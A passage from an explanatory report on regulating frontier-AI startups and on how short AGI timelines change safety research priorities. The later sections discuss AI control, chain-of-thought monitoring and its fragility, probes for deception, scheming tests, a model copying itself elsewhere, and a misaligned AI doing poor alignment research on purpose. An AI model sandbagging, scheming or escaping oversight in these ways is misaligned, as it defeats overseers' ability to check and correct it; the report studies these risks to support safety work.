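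The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, but Congress can override one, and by its express terms, SB 53 would then no longer apply. An override would change little for most of the startups now, because these laws require so little of them, but it would matter more later by stopping California from lowering its thresholds.

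### A government that owns shares

Investment gives Britain another route to influence, since its Sovereign AI fund holds a stake in London's Ineffable Intelligence. As a shareholder, the government can ask for access and information that no law entitles it to. It could also have required testing by its AI Security Institute, which examines the leading labs' models, as a condition of investing, but it is not known to have done so.

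The stake gives the government reasons to want Ineffable both to be tested and to succeed quickly. If the fund owned 1 per cent of the company, its shares would be worth $50 million at the $5 billion valuation Kahn reports, a trivial sum for a national budget. But a minister who has presented Ineffable as proof that Britain can compete in AI has more to lose politically if officials delay its first release. The conflict would be worst if Ineffable were the only British company near the frontier, because a strict rule would then apply only to the company the government had invested in.

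The government could reduce the conflict of interest by keeping the fund out of decisions about testing and regulation, and by publishing any safety terms attached to its investment. Selling the stake would remove the conflict but also end the access that comes with it. No British law like SB 53 is known to cover Ineffable, so for now the government probably has more influence over the company as a shareholder than as a regulator.

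### Slowing down without the newcomers

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both made proposals about slowing down. Amodei is delaying the training of Anthropic's next model until January, though smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model for capabilities research. This wait directly affects self-improvement, because each model will start helping to build the next one later.

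Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman want the first of their shared limits on superintelligence to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". Most of the startups aren't frontier labs, so it isn't clear whether this commitment is meant for them.

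Startups would hardly affect a six-week delay, because a company two years behind Anthropic would still be more than 22 months behind when it ended. They would matter more under a lasting cap, because the leaders would stop while everybody else kept going. FutureSearch's latest median forecast is that SSI and Thinking Machines will reach the frontier in June 2030. That forecast assumes the leaders keep improving, so the startups would catch up sooner if the leaders stopped. An agreement between three labs might therefore hold for a few years before the labs had to choose between breaking it and letting a newcomer pass them.

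The cap might also strengthen the newcomers. Researchers who wanted to keep building more powerful systems would have to leave the labs that had signed, and investors would know which companies could still promise superintelligence. A secretive startup would gain the most, because the leading labs couldn't tell how soon it would catch up.

The best time to ask startups to join an agreement to limit AI development is now, because a company far behind gives up nothing this year by accepting a limit it can't yet reach, and others could learn something about its plans if it refused. But the established labs kept their promises when doing so required little sacrifice and dropped several once competitors were close, so a startup's promise would need to be backed by something it couldn't withdraw. Competition law also restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so the labs may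 need a government's permission to make such a deal.

### Whether chips could bind them

Even a startup that keeps its methods secret can't easily hide its need for chips. Ineffable gets computing power from Google Cloud, Recursive has a deal with Amazon, Reflection rents from SpaceX, and SSI and Thinking Machines depend on Nvidia. A government could require these few suppliers to report any customer that uses enough chips for a very large training run, and to cut off any customer that breaks a shared limit. An inspector would need to count the chips and check how they were being used, but wouldn't have to understand the startup's research.

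CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers, whereas California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have placed obligations on companies that provide computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

Controlling chips would work best on companies that build the same kind of model as the leaders, and badly on those with the most unusual plans. If Sutskever found a method ten times as efficient as today's, SSI could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵, without attracting a supplier's attention. Flapping Airplanes wants models that learn from far less data. A limit on chips would achieve less if such models also needed less computing, but they might not, because a model can go over the same data many times. Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improved, but only if they knew about the improvements.

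The suppliers also have conflicts of interest. Nvidia has invested in SSI and Thinking Machines, and would lose a customer and part of its investment if it reported a violation. Google and SpaceX own competing labs, so giving them the power to cut off a startup would let them decide which of their rivals could operate. A public authority should therefore make that decision, and the suppliers should only provide the figures.

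### The risk of protecting the leaders

Opponents of strict rules argue that they would entrench the established labs. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, auditors and safety staff over billions of dollars in revenue, while a small one has to take it out of its research budget. The large labs also help to write the rules. OpenAI proposed the cap and the measure for it. It has also asked for SB 53 to cover models in training, which would probably cost it less than it would cost a company of 50 people, because OpenAI already monitors its own models during training. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the act's high thresholds because they give it a clear and narrow scope, but argues that the definition of a frontier model could be better.

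This is a serious objection to licences or compulsory approval before training, which could keep a newcomer waiting while its money ran out. People who fear that a few companies will control superintelligence have particular reason to worry about such rules. The objection applies less clearly to a cap on capability. The leaders would keep their customers and chips, but others could catch up, and a startup that reached the cap could then compete on price.

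The objection also has little force against requiring the richest startups to disclose their precautions. Ten safety specialists at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of 1 per cent of what SSI has raised but about 9 per cent of the $110 million Noeri raised. A threshold based on spending on computing would separate these companies much better than revenue does. Disclosure also needn't expose a startup's ideas to its rivals, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and keeps reports on internal use out of public records.

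## What short timelines change for safety research

Laws and agreements may slow some companies down, but researchers still have to work out how to make AGI safe before it arrives. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ by more than a decade, and nobody knows which is right. Researchers should choose different projects if AGI is three years away than if it is fifteen years away.

### A plan for two or three years

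In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research tries to write a safety plan for a hypothetical lab that expects to build AGI by 2027. The lab will follow his plan if it causes no more than three months' delay. He assumes that researchers will have better versions of today's tools but no breakthroughs, that governments will do little more than they do now, and that AGI will be a language model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

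Hobbhahn then sets two minimum goals. The lab must protect its model's weights well enough to stop most attacks by capable states, because other precautions do little good once somebody steals the model or it copies itself elsewhere. And the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research, perhaps tenfold, must not be secretly and successfully working against its developers. If the lab meets both goals, that AI can do much of the remaining research. He imagines it doing a century of human safety work in less than a year.

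This means researchers only have to get honest work from a system about as capable as they are, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Hobbhahn prioritizes security, testing for scheming, monitoring a model's reasoning and actions, and control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is scheming. He ranks interpretability and other basic research lower because "figuring out the fundamentals first is too risky of a bet".

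Some of the priority work is cheap, such as probes, which are small calculations on a model's internal activity that check for signs of something like deception. A lab could run thousands of them at almost no extra cost. *Expert Survey* (2025), which had 53 respondents, recommends that funders spend the first two years on independent tests of dangerous capabilities and on oversight tools. It puts AI-specific security, which takes longer, in years two to five because that work needs more than $10 million and a lot of coordination. A lab that expects AGI in three years therefore has to start on security immediately.

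The weakest part of the plan is handing the research over to AI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, that control can prevent severe harm without making a system try its best. A misaligned AI could do poor alignment research on purpose, and people would struggle to notice because new research is hard to check. Control might keep the lab safe from its first AI researcher and still leave it with a badly aligned successor.

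Hobbhahn also gives governments almost no role. A reader's comment under his post sketches a version that relies on them, which would add emergency plans, demonstrations to show officials AI's dangerous abilities, and a decision in advance about what the other labs should do if one gets far ahead.

### Why early arrival can deserve more than its odds

Even if AGI is unlikely to arrive early, it may be wrong for most safety work to assume that it will arrive late. Cotton-Barratt (2015) explains in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that each of today's researchers makes more difference if AGI comes early, because only they can work on its safety in time. If it comes late, many other people will have decades to do that work.

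He compares "soon", within 20 years, with "later", 20 to 70 years away. Nobody knows how hard the problem is, so he assumes that each doubling of total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. One more researcher-year then adds ten times as much to a problem that will get 100 of them as to a problem that will get 1,000. The relative value of work on early arrival is

(*p*ₛ/*p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ/*n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ/*r*ₛ)

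where *s* stands for soon and *l* for later, *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work will be to it, and *r* is the total work it will receive. Cotton-Barratt asked a few colleagues for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Extra work on early arrival was therefore about three times as valuable, although the median estimate made early arrival more than four times less likely.

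The estimates varied so much that multiplying the lowest answers gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153. The model also leaves out growth, even though a researcher who trains two others has done more than one person's work. In a second model, where today's work attracts more work later, Cotton-Barratt found work on late arrival to be about 50% more valuable. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had argued in an earlier paper that choosing a direction, gaining skills and recruiting people are most valuable when they happen early.

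Cotton-Barratt's models are more useful for showing that neither early nor late arrival should be neglected than for setting a budget. His 20-year period ends in 2035, and many forecasters now think AGI by then is quite likely. If we assume AGI is equally likely to arrive soon or later and leave the other estimates unchanged, the first model's ratio rises from 3.3 to 15. But those estimates are out of date too. Far more people work on the safety of language models now than in 2015, so an additional researcher preparing for early arrival is less valuable than a ratio of 15 suggests.

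### A quick project or a six-year programme

Suppose a funder can pay for either a one-year project to build a better monitor or a six-year programme to find out why models start to scheme. Suppose also that the programme would be worth twice as much as the monitor if it finished before AGI arrives, and that either would be worthless if it finished afterwards.

If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any point in Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years, the six-year programme has a 14/15 chance of finishing before AGI arrives. Under a much shorter forecast, AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in any three-year period, if it hasn't arrived already. The programme spans two such periods, so its chance of finishing in time is ½ × ½, or 1/4.

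| Forecast | Monitor finishes in time | Programme finishes in time | Expected value of monitor | Expected value of programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over 5 to 20 years | 100% | 93% | 1.00 | 1.87 |
| Median of three years | 79% | 25% | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Equal weight on both | 90% | 59% | 0.90 | 1.18 |

The programme is clearly better on the long forecast and the monitor on the short one. A funder who is unsure should prefer the programme unless the short forecast seems at least 75 per cent likely. A programme worth more than about 3.2 times as much as the monitor would be the better choice even on the short forecast. Ord makes the same argument in Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He says that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 per cent of its expected value because AGI could arrive first, but that this hardly matters if its impact would otherwise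 be ten times greater.

Funders should pay for both kinds of work, even though the calculation so far favours only one, because returns diminish as spending grows. The best monitoring project gets money first, for example, and the tenth best adds less. If each doubling of spending on a kind of work adds the same benefit, the funder should divide the budget in proportion to the expected values. A funder who gives the two forecasts equal weight would spend 43 per cent on quick work and 57 per cent on slow work. Quick work would get 61 per cent on the short forecast alone and 35 per cent on the long one.

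If the funder waits three years to see which forecast is right, the programme's chance of finishing in time falls from 59 to 43 per cent. If those three years pass without AGI, the short forecast becomes less credible, but the dates in the long one are now closer. A new six-year programme would then have a 57 per cent chance of finishing in time, almost the same as today.

A programme that publishes useful results every year has value even if it finishes late, although the example counts late research as worthless. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a programme that spreads its benefits over time. Its researchers would first build a guardrail that estimates how badly a user's request could turn out, and only later develop a new training method with much stronger guarantees.

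### What to fund while unsure

The shorter the timeline, the stronger the case for evaluations, monitoring, security and emergency planning over theory, training new researchers and building institutions. Ord's examples of slow work in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* include founding a research field, finishing a doctorate and rising to a senior post in government. His median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, but his 80 per cent range runs from three years to a hundred. He still leaves room for individuals to specialise, as long as the field as a whole covers every plausible date. Someone who can improve a lab's monitoring this year should do that, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution should take it.

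Some work is useful no matter when AGI arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination as examples. They also suggest choosing in advance which events should make planners revisit their assumptions, such as AI doing more than half of AI research. But they warn against relying on these events to trigger a response automatically, because AI has already passed several remarkable milestones without much change in policy.

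Theoretical safety research is slow, but AI may soon speed it up. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed in June 2026 that he expects superintelligence in about two to three years. Yet Resolution, the nonprofit he co-founded, is investing heavily in theory. Models can already propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs, so a project that would take people six years might take far less. The proofs that AI produced later in 2026 make this more plausible, although a proof about a simplified system may have little bearing on a real one.

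How much anyone can achieve in three years also depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a model in which the last and most capable AI is 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows unless researchers have learned to make it safer. To meet the limit, they must halve the danger almost six times, which takes about three years if each halving takes six months, but nearly twelve if each takes two years. Funders could therefore gain a lot from studies of which past safety research reduced risk.

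### Methods that depend on readable reasoning

Hobbhahn's plan depends heavily on monitoring a language model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with authors from several competing labs, calls such monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity".

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for monitoring a model's written reasoning to work. The first is that this reasoning exists and that the model needs it to solve complex problems. A model that reasons in internal numbers instead of words fails this condition. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists less obvious threats, such as accidentally letting the chain of thought influence a model's grades in training, which may teach the model to write whatever earns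 a good grade.

Hobbhahn thinks labs should accept twice the running cost for ordinary uses, and up to five times for high-stakes ones, to keep reasoning readable. Ord hopes for a moral norm against making it unreadable, like the one that discourages scientists from cloning people. Neither proposal helps much with a system that never learned from human text, such as the superlearner Ineffable plans. Other safety methods would carry over better:

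| Method | For a learner without human data |
|---|---|
| Reading its chain of thought | Unavailable unless it learns to reason in a language people understand |
| Building on good conduct learned from text | Unavailable at first |
| Having AI help people judge its actions | Possible, but someone must translate its concepts |
| Probing its internal activity | Possible, with new examples of what to look for |
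| Testing for dangerous abilities | Possible, but written tests need replacing |
| Sandboxes, limited access and logs of its actions | Largely unchanged |
| Protecting its weights from theft | Unchanged |

Probes offer some hope. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared language models that reason in words with ones that reason in internal states, using mathematics and question answering tasks. The hidden reasoning was not necessarily harder to monitor, though this depended on the task and the monitor. But the study compared only language models. To find deception inside a superlearner, researchers would first need examples of it deceiving someone, which they could perhaps get by staging situations in its simulated world where it benefits from lying.

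Shah and colleagues define today's approach to AI broadly enough to include reinforcement learning with search, the method behind AlphaGo, so parts of their plan would apply to Ineffable. But they admit that many of their plans would "no longer be appropriate" if developers abandoned the current approach. They also postpone dealing with the danger that an AI's goals drift as it learns in use, because current models learn too weakly for that. SSI's founder wants to build a powerful continual learner, which could make this danger real.

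If AGI arrives in two years, it will probably be a language model, because a new design needs time to catch up. Researchers who plan for early arrival can therefore reasonably specialise in language models, while those planning for 2040 should prefer methods that work on many designs. The risk of specialising is that a secretive startup's new design could suddenly work sooner than expected, and most of the safety methods developed for short timelines wouldn't fit it.

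Cotton-Barratt's formula can show whether to prepare for that surprise. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance, against 90 per cent for a language model, and gets a fiftieth as much research. An extra researcher would then be about 5.6 times as valuable preparing for the surprise as working on language models. But if secrecy makes work on an unseen design only a fifth as relevant, the researcher would be only 1.1 times as valuable. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a startup could make outside safety research much more useful by showing its design to a few trusted researchers.

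### What planning for early arrival can cost

Planning for AGI to arrive early can help bring it about. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts draw in money and talent, and compare this with Moore's law, a prediction about computer chips that the industry adopted as its schedule. A safety group that publicly predicts AGI within three years gives startups a claim they can use to raise money. Hobbhahn's assumption that nobody will stop racing could also discourage people from asking anyone to stop.

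The risk that announcing short timelines will speed up the race is a good reason to be careful about announcements, but a weak reason not to prepare, since a group can test models and improve security without promising a date. Irving expects superintelligence very soon and says governments should slow its development now. Research that makes AI more capable in the name of safety is more vulnerable to the objection, because it can speed up the race even if nobody mentions a timeline.

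Urgency can also exhaust people. Suppose a researcher works 50 per cent more than usual but burns out and quits after three years. A colleague working at a normal pace would match her total output after four and a half years, so working the extra hours gets more done only if AGI arrives before then. The chance of that is 65 per cent on the short forecast and zero on the long one, or about 32 per cent if both are weighted equally. Most researchers should therefore work at a pace they can sustain.

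If AGI comes late, some of the hurried work will be useless. Tests for 2027's models will be obsolete by 2040, although their writers will have learned to write better ones. The damage to researchers' credibility could last longer. Cotton-Barratt worried that work on early arrival would look silly afterwards, and Ord expects some people to treat safety concerns as discredited if 2027 passes uneventfully. Giving the public a range of dates, as Ord advises, reduces that risk.

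Ord suspects that governments still prepare too little for AGI arriving early, while safety researchers may already focus too much on that possibility. He isn't sure about the researchers, because nobody has a full picture of what they work on.

### What funders and institutes have changed

In April 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that powerful AI by 2030 was plausible. They therefore chose an "anytime" approach, which favours safeguards the company can quickly add to its existing training methods over safeguards that have stronger theoretical guarantees but might come too late.

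In July 2026, the AI Futures Project followed its forecast *AI 2027* with a policy proposal, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and keep all chips in data centres that both countries can audit. The proposal aims to gain time rather than to use the remaining time better, and it needs two governments that distrust each other to agree quickly.

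Funders already had reasons to spend quickly. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* modelled how fast philanthropists should spend and concluded that they should probably increase their spending immediately. The FTX Foundation, which the paper named as one of the important funders, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it. Money saved for later research can therefore be lost even if AGI takes longer to arrive.
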